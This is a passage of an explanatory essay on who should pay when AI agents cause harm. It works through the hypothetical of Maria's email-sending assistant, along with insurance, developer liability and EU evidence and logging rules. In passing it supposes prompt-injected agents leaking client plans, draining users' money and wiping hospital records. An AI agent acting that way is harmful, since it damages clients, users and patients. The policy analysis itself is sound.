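Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the assistant leaks plans and costs a client $300,000. Maria's practice could pay at most $60,000, and half of such leaks are never traced. The average harm is $3,000 a year, but Maria should expect to pay only $300. If letting the assistant send email is worth $1,000 a year to her, she will keep that ability, although on average it does three times that much harm to her clients.

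Courts could try to make up for the untraced leaks by doubling compensation in the cases they do see. That wouldn't change Maria's decision, because she would owe $600,000 and still have only $60,000. Compulsory insurance would help more. An insurer that had to cover the full $300,000 would pay out an average of $1,500 a year and charge at least that, so Maria would give up sending email or accept limits in return for a lower premium. But insurers would need to be willing to sell the cover, and some are becoming less willing.

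Lawmakers could also place more of the liability on developers, who usually have more money than users and can improve every copy of an agent at once. If a campaign stole $4,800 from each of 10,000 users, a large developer could survive paying the $48 million, but a small one might not. Maria would also have less reason to limit the assistant's access if the developer paid for everything. Dividing the loss gives both of them a reason to take precautions, though courts then have to decide what each could have prevented.

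Tracing is harder with injection than with most accidents, because the agent's logs may look legitimate. Better records would raise q. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record relevant activity, such as access to data, but users can opt out, and those who do could lose the evidence for their own claims. Under the new liability directive, courts can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. Even with good evidence, few people would hire a lawyer over $4,800. The EU lets consumers bring some of these claims together, including for breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act, but Maria doesn't count as a consumer because she was acting for her business.

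Compensation also comes after the harm, and if a patient dies because someone wiped a hospital's records, money can't undo the death. Governments rarely rely on liability alone for dangers like this. For example, they require drivers to carry insurance and also ban cars without working brakes from the road.
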